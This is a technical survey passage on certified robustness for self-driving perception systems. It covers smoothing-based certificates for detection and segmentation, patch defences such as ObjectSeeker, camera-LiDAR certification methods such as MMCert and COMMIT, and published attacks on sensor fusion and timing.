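The method estimates these percentiles from 2,000 copies, so it must allow for sampling error. At the chosen confidence of 99.999%, the bounds are roughly the 100th-lowest and 100th-highest of the 2,000 values. This confidence applies to each bound separately. An image with ten boxes has 100 bounds, so the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 0.1%.

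### Matching boxes across noisy copies

To take a median, the method has to know which box in one copy corresponds to which box in another. Chiang and colleagues turn each list of boxes into a list of fixed slots:

1. Describe each box by five numbers: its four edges and a number for its label.
2. Sort the boxes into bins by label and by the cell of a 3 × 3 grid that contains the box's centre.
3. Within each bin, order the boxes by location.
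4. Fill the unused slots with infinity.
5. Compute the median and the two bounds for each number in each slot.

Suppose a bin normally contains two cars, and the detector misses the first one in 6% of 2,000 noisy copies. In those 120 copies, the second car moves up into the first slot. The bounds for the first slot then stretch to cover both cars, and the upper bound for the second slot becomes infinite, so the second box might disappear. Neither car is likely to get a certificate, even though the detector found the first one in 94% of the copies.

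If the bounds are finite and the label is constant, the method finds the worst box the bounds allow. Each of the four edges can take its lowest or highest value, which gives 16 boxes to check, and all of them must have an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 80 tall passes if every edge can move by 5 pixels, since the worst IoU is about 0.66. A distant pedestrian of 10 by 20 pixels fails even if every edge can move by only 2 pixels.

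Certified precision divides the number of boxes that pass by the largest number of boxes any perturbation in the set could produce, so it also accounts for false detections. Chiang and colleagues combine certified precision and recall into a certified average precision. They tested three detectors on 5,000 images from COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

| Detector | Average precision, undefended | After smoothing | Certified |
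|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

The perturbations in these tests are tiny. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change nearly five times the limit.

Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's score by about 17 percentage points, and the certified score is another 28 points lower. Box matching seems to cause a good part of the second drop, because better sorting and binning alone raised the certified score from 1.2% to 4.2%. The proof may also understate the detector's robustness, since recall fell by only 1.1% when Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector. However, their attack estimated the detector's response from just five noisy copies per step, and a stronger attack might do more damage. Chiang and colleagues describe the certified scores as far below what real applications need.

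### Segmentation: one test for every pixel or point

Segmentation gives each pixel of an image, or each point of a point cloud, one label, such as "road" or "pedestrian". This avoids the matching problem, so voting works again, but each pixel needs its own certificate. An image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels needs about 2.1 million certificates, and if each has an error probability of 0.001, about 2,100 of them could be wrong.

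Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, limit the probability that any certificate in the image is wrong. They set a threshold τ, for example 0.75. For each pixel, a statistical test checks whether the base model gives the most common label to more than a fraction τ of all possible noisy copies of the image. If the evidence is too weak, the method abstains on that pixel, so that one ambiguous pixel doesn't ruin the certificate for the rest. The remaining pixels share the certified radius σ · Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

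Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a vote at least as one-sided as the one observed if the true share were no higher than τ. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for N tests, accepts a pixel only if its p-value is at most α/N, where α is the error probability allowed for the whole image. The Holm-Bonferroni correction gives the same overall guarantee but can accept more pixels. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/N, the second with α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

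For example, if four pixels have p-values of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.002, and α is 0.001, Bonferroni compares each p-value with 0.00025 and accepts one pixel. Holm-Bonferroni compares them in turn with 0.00025, 0.00033, 0.0005 and 0.001, and accepts three.

The correction makes the test strict for a large image. With 2.1 million pixels, 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, Bonferroni requires a pixel to get the same label in at least 98 copies. Under Holm-Bonferroni, 97 are enough once about four fifths of the pixels have passed. A higher threshold gives a larger radius but needs more copies. At τ = 0.95, a pixel would not pass even if it got the same label in all 100 copies, and Fischer and colleagues used 500.

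They tested the method on 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. At half resolution and a radius of 0.17, it correctly labelled and certified 88% of pixels, abstained on 6%, and took 76 seconds per image. An undefended network labelled 96% correctly. At quarter resolution, with 500 copies and more noise, the method certified 77% at a radius of 0.82 and took 230 seconds.

These shares give the most weight to large areas such as road and sky. A pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels covers 0.05% of the image, so a method could fail on every such pedestrian and still certify 88% of pixels. A score that weights all classes equally fell further, from 0.76 for the undefended network to 0.54. The method also tends to abstain where classes meet, which is where a planner needs the outline of a person or a kerb. Certified labels don't separate individual objects either, so two pedestrians standing together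 may form a single region.

For point clouds, Fischer and colleagues labelled the parts of computer-designed objects from the ShapeNet dataset, not LiDAR scans. Each object had 2,048 points. At a radius of 0.17, they certified correct labels for 62% of points and abstained on 32%, while an undefended network labelled 90% correctly. Raising τ to 0.99 increased the radius to 0.58 but lowered the share certified correct to 20%. Labels fluctuate more than they do in images because noise can move a point from one part of an object to another.

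Giving the network the direction the surface faces at each point raised the 62% to 78%. However, the experiment added no noise to these directions, so the certificate holds only if an attacker cannot change them. A vehicle would have to calculate them from the LiDAR points, so an attacker who moved the points would change the directions too.

### Patches: removing the attacker's pixels

The L2 certificates above do not cover a printed sticker, which requires a patch certificate that holds wherever the patch appears in the image. For classifiers, *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes two guarantees. Certified recovery means that the label stays the same. Certified detection means that the system issues a warning if a patch changes the label. Here, "detection" means noticing an attack, not finding objects.

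PatchCleanser provides certified recovery for any image classifier. It covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch. If the classifier gives the correct label to the clean image under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final label. According to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), such methods are usually tested with a patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of an ImageNet image. The paper's own experiments use patches up to 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image.

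*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) extends patch certificates to object detectors. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where the image contains an object. Each feature of the second network depends only on a window of 33 by 33 pixels, and neighbouring windows are 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most 8 by 8 features, out of 48 by 48 for an image of 416 by 416 pixels. If the second network detects an object where the first has no box, the system raises an alarm.

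In their proof, Xiang and Mittal consider every possible patch position and set the affected features to zero, the lowest value the method allows. If enough evidence of the object remains at every position, no patch can hide the object from both networks. The system will then either detect part of the object or raise the alarm, but the proof doesn't cover whether the label is correct.

On camera images from the driving dataset KITTI, DetectorGuard with the YOLOv4 detector certified 30.6% of objects against a patch far from the object, 10.9% against one close by and 2.1% against one on the object itself. A hypothetical detector that was perfect on clean images would have raised the first figure only to 32.0%, so almost all of the shortfall comes from the second network. The patch covered about 0.6% of the image. If the camera had an 80-degree horizontal field of view, a poster 60 centimetres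 wide would reach the certified size at about 10 metres and exceed it at closer range.

False alarms occurred on 1.7% of clean KITTI images. At ten images a second, that would average one about every six seconds, though they would probably come in clusters. An attacker might also trigger the alarm on purpose with a suitable poster, which would stop any vehicle that brakes at every alarm.

### ObjectSeeker

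*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) replaced the alarm with a detection. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and then the other, and runs an ordinary detector on what remains. This takes 120 runs, plus one on the full image. Any line that doesn't cross the patch has one side without attacked pixels, so the method needs no advance knowledge of the patch's size or shape.

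A car may now appear in dozens of masked images, often only in part. The method discards a box from a masked image if a single box from the full image has the same label and covers more than 60% of it. It then merges the remaining boxes that overlap.

An attacker could exploit this step by adding a misleading box to the full image, so the proof allows for the worst such box. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 units of area, and a masked image without the patch yields a good box of 40 units, 4 of them outside the pedestrian. A misleading box has to cover more than 24 of those 40 units to get the good box discarded. At most 4 of the covered units lie outside the pedestrian, so the misleading box covers more than 20 units of the pedestrian. Whether or not the good box is discarded, the final list contains a box with the correct label on at least part of the pedestrian.

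In the main experiments, any overlap with the object was enough. The table shows the YOLOR detector's certified recall against one square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC is another benchmark of everyday scenes, with 20 kinds of object.

| Method and dataset | Patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, VOC | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
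| DetectorGuard, COCO | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall was the same for a patch on the object as for a patch anywhere in the image, so the last column applies to an attacker who can place the patch freely. ObjectSeeker reduces ordinary accuracy slightly, with average precision on VOC falling from 94.3% to 92.9%. Spreading the runs over eight graphics cards and optimising the software let it process 25 images a second.

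A second patch makes the method much slower, because it has to combine masks in pairs, and 120 masks form more than 7,000 pairs. With two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall on 200 VOC images was 51.7%, 24.6% and 5.1% for the three positions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) calls this growth in computation a significant barrier to wider use. In its tests with one to three patches, the uncertified defences PAD and NutNet kept average precision above 80% and outperformed the certified ones. Those results are empirical and come from a single attack.

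### What a certified detection guarantees

Patch certificates for detectors mainly address attacks that hide objects. Xiang and Mittal argue that a vehicle can still stop if it misclassifies an oncoming car as a pedestrian, so detecting the object matters more than classifying it correctly. But the planner also needs an estimate of how much of the lane the object blocks. A certified box may cover only the corner of a lorry, making the rest of the lane look free.

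ObjectSeeker's measure doesn't penalise boxes that are too large, either. A box labelled "car" that filled the whole image would count as a detection of every car in it. Neither defence limits how many false detections a patch can cause. Median smoothing limits the position and number of boxes, but only for perturbations far smaller than those a sticker causes.

Both patch proofs also need the true boxes from a labelled test set. In traffic, the software can therefore run the defence but not the proof, so it cannot determine whether the guarantee covers the pedestrian ahead. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the related problem of certifying inputs that an attacker may already have patched. Among other successors, *PatchCURE* (2023) aims to reduce the computation that patch defences need, and Yatsura and colleagues developed a certified patch defence for segmentation in 2022. Xiang, Sitawarin and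 colleagues survey the techniques that work across classification, detection and segmentation.

### Why LiDAR detectors are harder to certify

A LiDAR detector receives tens of thousands of points per scan, most from the road, buildings and vegetation. Many detectors first divide the space into voxels (small boxes of equal size) or pillars (vertical columns), most of which are empty. The network then processes a summary of the points in each voxel or pillar. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) attributes difficulties with small objects to the spatial detail lost in this step.

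The network's input can jump when a point crosses a voxel boundary. If voxels are 20 centimetres wide, moving a point from 19.9 to 20.1 centimetres puts it in the second voxel instead of the first, which may leave the first empty and make the second occupied. A Lipschitz certificate needs a limit on how fast the output changes as points move, and no such limit holds across this jump.

Bound propagation has to consider every voxel a point could reach. If an attacker can move each point by up to 1 centimetre along each axis, and the points fall evenly within the voxels, about 10% of points could cross a voxel boundary on any one axis and about 27% on at least one of the three. A car with 230 points would have about 62 that could change voxels, which allows more than 4 billion billion combinations of voxel assignments. 3DCertify avoided this problem in its single-object results because PointNet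 takes coordinates directly instead of using a grid.

Voting over groups of points already leaves too few points per group when classifying a single distant object, and dividing a whole scan makes the shortage worse. With PointCert's 400 groups, a car with 230 points would contribute less than one point to the average group. *3DPillars* (2025) reports a scene in which, even without an attack, its detector missed a distant pedestrian and a distant cyclist because they had too few points.

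Gaussian smoothing can handle the jumps, since its proof makes no assumptions about the base model. With σ = 5 centimetres and 100,000 unanimous votes, the certified radius would be about 19 centimetres for the whole scan. An attacker could use up that radius by shifting each of the 60 points on a distant car by 2.5 centimetres.

Median smoothing would also need changes for 3D boxes. Headings of 179° and −179° differ by only 2°, but they lie at opposite ends of a sorted list, so a small fluctuation could give bounds that span the whole circle. Measuring headings from a reference direction would avoid this in most cases. Bounding the overlap is harder, because the box with the least overlap may have a heading between the two bounds, so checking combinations of extreme values is not enough. *COMMIT* (2024) derives a lower bound on the IoU for this case.

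### How current LiDAR detectors fail under attack

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, published in July 2026, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues attacked two older and two newer detectors. The table shows how much of its average precision on nuScenes each detector lost when an attack added, deleted or shifted points. In each cell, the first figure is for cars and the second is for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

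| Detector | Grid | Clean score, all classes | Points added | Points deleted | Points shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | pillars | 35.9 | 85% / 37% | 26% / 18% | 10% / 24% |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | pillars | 66.9 | 32% / 55% | 25% / 41% | 20% / 39% |
| CenterPoint (older) | voxels | 58.0 | 4% / 22% | 15% / 32% | 66% / 86% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | voxels | 70.5 | 8% / 32% | 21% / 35% | 39% / 82% |

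Shifted points harmed the voxel detectors most, while the pillar detectors were generally more vulnerable to added points. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that pillar detectors are less sensitive to small movements because they combine all the points in a vertical column, but easier to disturb with extra points because the columns are coarse. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the grid, because the detectors also differ in other parts of their networks. The researchers also chose the attacks so that each detector would face at least one suited to its weaknesses, which probably made the difference larger.

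Objects with more points were usually harder to attack, but shifting points fooled the two voxel detectors about equally often at any density, as did adding points against PointPillars. Objects within 20 metres were also mostly harder to attack than those at 35 to 50 metres, but attacks that shifted points worked about equally well at all distances.

To test whether the position of the changes matters, Chandorkar and colleagues split each object's points between an inner box, scaled to 80% of the true one, and the space around it. Shifting points did similar damage in both regions, but deleting points did considerably more damage in the inner one. A point budget counts all points equally, so a certificate for deletions has to hold even if the attacker deletes the most important ones.

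Most of the errors were missed objects. Among the objects the detectors still found, the heading was the most sensitive part of the box. When an attack deleted points, FocalFormer3D missed relatively few objects but predicted the wrong heading for many of those it found. A planner uses the heading to predict where a vehicle will go, so a certificate for LiDAR detection would have to bound the heading as well as the position.

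Searches of preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no certification method designed for a 3D detector that uses LiDAR alone. The closest match was *COMMIT*, which is designed for systems that combine cameras and LiDAR but also reports certified results for the LiDAR detector SECOND.

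## Certifying camera and LiDAR together

A fused detector receives a camera image and a LiDAR scan of the same scene, so its certificate has to bound changes to both. An image certificate works badly when applied to the two inputs joined into one list of numbers, because the sensors' data differ in units and size, the limits on the two sensors don't combine into a single ball, and one event on the road often changes both inputs at once.

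MMCert and COMMIT treat the sensors separately. MMCert takes a vote over small random samples of each sensor's data, and its guarantee covers attackers who change a limited number of pixels. COMMIT adds noise to both sensors' data, and its guarantee covers a range of physical changes, such as the car ahead turning by up to 30 degrees.

### Why a single ball doesn't fit two sensors

Suppose an attacker can change the camera image by an L2 norm of at most 1, with colour values between 0 and 1, and can move the LiDAR points by an L2 norm of at most 10 metres. The perturbation set pairs every allowed image with every allowed scan, so it is the product of the two sets. The smallest L2 ball that contains it has a radius of √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05. This ball also includes images that differ from the original by that much, about ten times the attacker's limit. An image certificate for the joined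 list would have to cover those images too, but even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of only 1.9.

Changing the units helps only partly. If one unit of LiDAR change stands for 10 metres, both limits equal 1 and the ball shrinks to a radius of √2, which still allows 41% more change to either sensor than the attacker can make. Counting changed values has the same problem. An attacker who can change 20 pixels and 5 LiDAR points makes 25 changes in total, but a certificate for any 25 changes must also hold when all 25 are to LiDAR points.

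The joined list also requires the same noise level for both sensors, so a level that suits the camera may ruin the LiDAR scan. Noise of σ = 0.25 makes an image grainy but typically moves a LiDAR point by more than 40 centimetres.

Random sampling can work poorly when one input is much larger than the other. One of the two tasks in *MMCert* is to recognise emotions from video clips, each with 108 picture frames and 79,380 audio frames. A random sample of 3,000 frames from the combined list contains about four picture frames on average, and about one sample in 60 contains none.

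Finally, a physical event changes the image and the scan in a linked way. When the car ahead turns, both show it at the same angle, and a printed object that misleads both sensors also changes pixels and points together. A product set omits this link, so it includes an image of the car turned left paired with a scan of the car turned right. The certificate should cover that pair if an attacker can replace one sensor's data, but it doesn't need to if the only threat is a physical change such as the car turning.

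### MMCert: separate samples from each sensor

MMCert extends PointGuard's subset voting to two sensors. It draws k₁ elements at random from the camera data and, independently, k₂ from the LiDAR data, and the base model makes a prediction from both samples together. MMCert repeats this many times and takes the majority label. It certifies that label if p − q, the same lower bound on the label's lead as in PointGuard, is large enough for the assumed attack. For segmentation, it counts the votes separately for each pixel.

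A pair of samples escapes the attack only if it misses the changed elements in both sensors, so the two probabilities multiply. Let s₁ be the share of camera samples that contain none of the r₁ modified pixels, and s₂ the corresponding share for the LiDAR. For a sensor with n elements and sample size k, this share is C(n−r, k) / C(n, k). Apart from a tiny rounding term, the label is certain to stay the same if

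p − q ≥ 2 − 2 · s₁ · s₂

For deletions, the lead only has to reach 1 − s₁ · s₂. With a single sensor, both conditions reduce to PointGuard's.

The driving experiment used KITTI Road, a dataset in which each camera pixel is labelled as free road or not. Each scene has a colour image and a depth image, both 375 by 1,242 pixels (465,750 in each image). The researchers drew 9,000 pixels from the colour image and 1,000 from the depth image, 100 times per scene. Because the official test images have no public labels, the researchers set aside 58 of the 289 labelled scenes for testing. They used the Holm-Bonferroni correction to limit the error probability to 0.001 for all the pixels of a scene together.

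If an attacker modifies 10 pixels in each image, about 82.3% of the colour samples and 97.9% of the depth samples contain no modified pixel, so about 80.5% of the pairs are unaffected. The winning label then needs a lead of at least 39 percentage points.

The researchers compared MMCert with randomized ablation, an earlier method for single images that keeps a random selection of pixels and hides the rest. To apply it to two images, they combined the pixels of both into one list and drew 10,000 from it. For every combination of changes they tried, MMCert certified a higher share of correct pixels and a larger overlap with the true road area than randomized ablation did.

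### How many changed pixels MMCert can cover

A lead can't exceed 100 percentage points, so s₁ · s₂ must be at least one half. This limits the certificate even with a perfect base model and unlimited samples. When the attacker changes the same number of pixels in both images, the limit is 31 in each, because at 32 the share of unaffected pairs falls just below one half. Thirty-one pixels are less than 0.01% of an image.

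The table gives the same limit for other attackers. In the first two rows, the first number counts colour pixels and the second counts depth pixels.

| Attacker changes | MMCert, 9,000 + 1,000 | Randomized ablation, 10,000 in all |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers in both images | 31 + 31 | 32 + 32 |
| Four times as many depth pixels | 24 + 96 | 12 + 48 |
| Colour image only | 35 | 64 |
| Depth image only | 322 | 64 |

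Separate sample sizes therefore help when the attacker can change more pixels from one sensor than from the other. Drawing few pixels from the more exposed sensor makes it likely that a sample misses all the changed ones. When the attacker changes equal numbers of pixels from both sensors, the theoretical limit is practically the same for both methods. *MMCert* attributes its advantage in that case to the base model having an easier task, because it always receives a fixed number of pixels from each sensor. The paper's tests of different sample sizes fit this pattern, since the ratio of k₁ to k₂ mattered little when the attacker changed equal numbers of pixels and mattered more as the numbers diverged.

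With 100 samples, the real limit is lower. Certifying hundreds of thousands of pixels at once requires a large allowance for sampling error, which by the standard formula reduces 31 to 17. (The formula printed in the paper leaves no margin for a label that receives no votes. It would give 24.)

The small number of samples also explains the paper's most striking comparison. In the emotion task, MMCert certified more than 40% of the clips against an attacker who modifies eight picture frames and eight audio frames, while randomized ablation certified none. Against that attacker, randomized ablation needs a vote share of about 96%, but 100 unanimous votes prove a share of only 93%, so it would have scored zero with any base model. With 1,000 samples, a unanimous vote would have been enough. MMCert's own score fell to zero at ten modified frames of each kind, also because there were too few samples.

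The LiDAR input in the road experiment is a depth image, not a point cloud. It stores one distance per pixel on a fixed grid, so an attacker can change values but can't add or delete any. A LiDAR scan has about 100,000 points, only some of them in the camera's view, and the image has 465,750 pixels, so most pixels must be empty or filled in from their neighbours. If they are filled in, one false LiDAR point may change many pixels and use up much of the budget. An appendix explains how to score a segmented point cloud when an attacker adds points, by counting each added point as an error, but the experiments don't test this.

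The certificate also covers only the labels of road pixels, so it doesn't guarantee that the system finds a particular car or places a box around it.

### COMMIT: certifying a range of angles or distances

A car that turns by a few degrees changes far more than 31 pixels, so a pixel budget can't cover it. *COMMIT*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, describes such a change by its angle or distance. For each value, a simulator produces the matching image and scan. The perturbation set is therefore one-dimensional and contains only matched pairs, whereas a product set also contains mismatched ones.

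The method uses median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies and takes the median of each output number:

1. Divide the range into small steps, such as 0.1 degrees, and generate the image and the scan at each step.
2. Find the largest L2 distance between neighbouring images, Mx, and between neighbouring scans, Mp.
3. At each step, add noise of level σx to the image and σp to the points, and run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies.
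4. Use Mx and Mp to work out how far the median could move between two steps.
5. Take the worst result over all steps as the guarantee for the whole range.

For the fourth step, dividing each sensor's data by its own noise level gives both sensors noise of level 1. The usual proof for Gaussian noise then applies to the rescaled data, and the distances combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. The median at any point in the range is at least as high as this percentile of the outputs at the nearest step:

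Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²))

Suppose neighbouring images and neighbouring scans each differ by 0.4 times their noise level. The square root is then √0.32, or about 0.57, and Φ(−0.57) is about 0.29. The median can't fall below the 29th percentile or, by symmetry, rise above the 71st. If the 29th percentile of the confidence score is above 0.8 at every step, the smoothed detector reports the car with confidence above 0.8 at every angle in the range, including those between the steps.

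The lower limit would be the 34th percentile if only one sensor changed, and the 8th if both ratios were 1. Smaller steps bring the limit closer to the median but need more computation. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, *COMMIT* uses 600 steps of 0.1 degrees, which takes 600,000 detector runs per scene. A grid that also covered distance, in 500 steps of one centimetre, would have 300,000 combinations and need 300 million runs per scene.

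The theorem allows a different noise level for each sensor, but the main experiments use the same value for both sensors (0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for distance), so they don't show how much separate noise levels would help.

### The fine-partition assumption

The proof checks distances only between inputs at the ends of each interval, so it needs to rule out larger differences within the interval. *COMMIT* assumes that if an interval is small enough, no two inputs within it differ by more than the inputs at its ends. The paper describes this fine-partition assumption as hard to prove and tests it by plotting distances between simulated images from six locations. In each interval, the images at the ends were the furthest apart. The reported test doesn't include point clouds.

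The assumption can fail for a real LiDAR scan. Suppose a beam hits the car's wing mirror at the start and end of a step, but midway through it passes through the gap beside the mirror and hits a wall 20 metres farther away. The scans at the start and end are nearly identical, but the distance measured by that beam in the middle scan is 20 metres longer than in either of them.

A beam at the edge of the car causes a different problem. If it hits the car at one end of the step and the wall at the other, the assumption may hold, but Mp is at least 20 metres. That is 80 times the noise level at σp = 0.25, which makes the certificate worthless. One such beam is enough, because Mp is the largest distance over the whole range. With 1,000 noisy copies per step, a useful certificate requires neighbouring scans to differ by less than about 0.7 metres in total. The published certificates suggest that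 the simulated scans contained no such jumps, although a real scan of a turning car would.

The proof also requires every scan in the range to have the same number of points. When a real car turns, some beams that used to hit it may miss it and never return, which changes the number of points.

### Bounding the overlap of two boxes

Percentiles give a lower and an upper limit for each of the seven numbers that describe a 3D box. From these limits, COMMIT computes a lower bound on the box's IoU with the true box. In the view from above, it draws the smallest convex outline around all the positions and headings the limits allow. Any part of this outline outside the true box counts as lost overlap. A similar calculation for the height gives a lower bound on the shared volume and an upper bound on the combined volume.

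The bound is valid but loose, because a box can't stick out on all sides at once. Take a car 4.8 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and suppose the size and heading are exact.

| Possible position error along each axis | True worst IoU | COMMIT's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 20 cm | 0.59 | 0.41 |

COMMIT certifies a box if the bound is at least 0.5. With errors of up to 20 centimetres, the worst possible box still reaches 0.5, but the formula gives a bound below that. Some of the zeros in the results may therefore come from the loose bound and not from the detectors.

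### What COMMIT certified

The test scenes come from the driving simulator CARLA. Each has one car directly ahead, in one of three colours, with or without buildings and pedestrians nearby. There are 62 scenes for rotation and 62 for distance. The distance tests run from 10 to 15 metres because all the detectors were accurate below 10 metres and much worse at 15. The camera image is 64 by 87 pixels. If its field of view is 80 degrees, a car 15 metres away is about six pixels wide.

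The published version of *COMMIT* tests five detectors, one more than the preprint. In the table, "detected" means the confidence is provably at least 0.8, and "well placed" means the IoU is provably at least 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation up to 30°: detected | Rotation up to 30°: well placed | Distance 10–15 m: detected | Distance 10–15 m: well placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.81% | 0% | 27.42% | 0% |
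| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.00% | 53.23% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | unclear | 0% | 85.48% | 0% |

The paper prints 99.71% for the unclear entry, probably by mistake. With 62 scenes, the highest possible value below 100% is 98.39%. A certified figure also shouldn't exceed the 93.55% that MVX-Net achieved under attack in the same test.

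The detectors rank differently by confidence and by box position. Under rotation, FocalsConv is the best detector by confidence, and the camera-only MonoCon beats the fused CLOCs, but CLOCs is the only detector with any certificates for box position. The paper's introduction reports certified detection in all scenes and certified boxes in 53.23% of them, but the first figure is for FocalsConv and the second is for CLOCs. No detector in the table achieves both. A planner needs a box that is both confident and well placed, and CLOCs can have certificates for both in at most half of the rotation scenes.

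The distance results also leave the ranking unclear. CLOCs ranks first on both measures in the paper's text, but in its table MVX-Net has a higher certified detection rate, 85.48% against 61.29% for CLOCs.

CLOCs combines SECOND with a camera detector, so comparing CLOCs with SECOND alone shows what the camera adds. The table gives the share of scenes with a certified box for increasing ranges of rotation.

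| Rotation up to | 10° | 15° | 20° | 25° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND (LiDAR only) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs (camera and LiDAR) | 100% | 87.10% | 69.35% | 67.74% | 53.23% |

For rotations of up to 20 degrees, the LiDAR-only detector, SECOND, has at least as many certificates as the fused one. Fusion helps only for wider ranges, where SECOND's certified rate drops from 100% to 0% in a single step. This drop seems to come from the proof, because SECOND still placed the box correctly in 96.77% of scenes under attack at 25 degrees. The gap between certified results and results under attack is even larger for MVX-Net, whose smoothed version placed the box correctly in every attacked scene for both rotation and distance but received no certificates for box position.

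SECOND's 0% for detection should also be interpreted carefully. At rotations of up to 20 degrees, the smoothed detector provably placed the box correctly in all scenes, but its confidence didn't reach 0.8. Confidence scales differ between detectors, so a threshold that suits one may be too strict for another. The detection column therefore partly measures how high each network's confidence is under noise.

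Smoothing changed the detectors' behaviour. With rotations of up to 20 degrees, CLOCs kept its confidence above 0.8 in every scene without smoothing and in half of the scenes with it. At 30 degrees, it did so in 3.23% of scenes without smoothing and 50% with it.

These attacks test an angle every 0.01 degrees, or about 6,000 angles per scene. Because only the angle varies, this search leaves little untested. The certificate also covers the angles in between, but only under the fine-partition assumption and with 95% confidence. If that confidence level applies to each scene separately, about three of the 62 certificates could be wrong.

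The simulation was also easier than real driving. All five detectors had an average precision of 100% on ordinary simulated images, but on the real KITTI benchmark MonoCon scores 19% and the others score between 78% and 86%.

### Attacks on one sensor of a fused system

*COMMIT* concludes that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones. But its tests always change both sensors consistently, so they don't show what happens when an attacker changes only one. According to *MMCert*, Cheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attack on the camera alone can defeat a fused driving system, and the camera is considered the cheaper sensor to compromise.

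*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for cameras combined with radar, which locates objects by reflected radio waves. The researchers, who are not the group that developed FreqCert, tested five fusion models on the nuScenes dataset. Two detect objects, and three estimate the distance to everything in the image. The researchers attacked one sensor at a time. They blurred or distorted the camera images in eight ways, and for the radar, they removed points, added false ones or changed the measured distances.

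The table shows the relative change in each model's main score, which is average precision for detection models (lower is worse) and average error for depth models (higher is worse).

| Model | Task | Strong vertical motion blur | 70% of radar points removed | 50% more radar points, all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | detection | −25% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN | detection | −25% | −3% | −7% |
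| RC-PDA | depth | +175% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave | depth | +412% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN | depth | +333% | +2% | +1% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the detection models as comparatively robust to radar attacks and attribute this to the models' design. The detectors usually propose objects from the camera image first, keep only the radar points that match these proposals, and give little weight to doubtful points. Because the models hardly depend on the radar, false radar points have little effect, but intact radar data can't replace a damaged image either.

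The 25% drop may understate the damage to the view ahead, because the researchers altered images from only the front camera, one of six on nuScenes vehicles. At the highest strength, seven of the eight camera attacks reduced RADIANT's score from 0.363 to between 0.270 and 0.272. If the score covers all six cameras, such similar results probably mean that the detector missed nearly everything in front of the vehicle and that the remaining score came from the other five views.

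The strengths of the camera and radar attacks aren't directly comparable. Strong blur affects the whole front image, while removing 70% of the radar points leaves the rest intact. A radar attack aimed at one particular car might do more harm than the average suggests. CRN's score without an attack also differs, at 0.473 in the camera tests and 0.575 in the radar tests, so the relative changes are more informative than the scores themselves.

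The study's summary of the depth results says that even mild motion blur increased the error by 251%, which is the figure for the worst model, Cam&mmWave. The error increased by about 104% for DORN and about 48% for RC-PDA.

### Old data with a new timestamp

Fusion software has to pair each image with a LiDAR scan from the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) showed that delaying one sensor's data can be enough to defeat the detector. The paper's attack, DejaVu, pairs current data from one sensor with older data from the other, without altering any pixels or points.

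The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through the diagnostic port or a faulty software update. From there, the attack can take several routes:

- The attacker disturbs the protocol that keeps the clocks of the vehicle's computers in agreement. This protocol doesn't check who sent a message.
- A compromised sensor computer attaches false timestamps to its data.
- A malicious program poses as the LiDAR on the vehicle's messaging system, records scans and sends them again later with new timestamps.

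Delaying the LiDAR by a single frame reduced the average precision of car detection by up to 88.5%. Object tracking, which follows each object from frame to frame, depended more on the camera. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. Shahriar and colleagues also ran the attack on a hardware testbed and in a simulation with the Autoware driving software, where it caused collisions and braking for objects that weren't there.

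A LiDAR scan that is one frame old can make a detector fail. At ten scans a second, a frame lasts 0.1 seconds. If the distance to a 4.8-metre car changes at 30 km/h, the car's relative position shifts by about 83 centimetres in that time. A perfect box around the old position then has an IoU of only about 0.70 with the true one, and KITTI's usual requirement for cars is 0.7. At higher relative speeds, a detector that follows the LiDAR falls below this threshold even if it processes the old scan without error. This applies to parked cars too, because the self-driving vehicle is moving.

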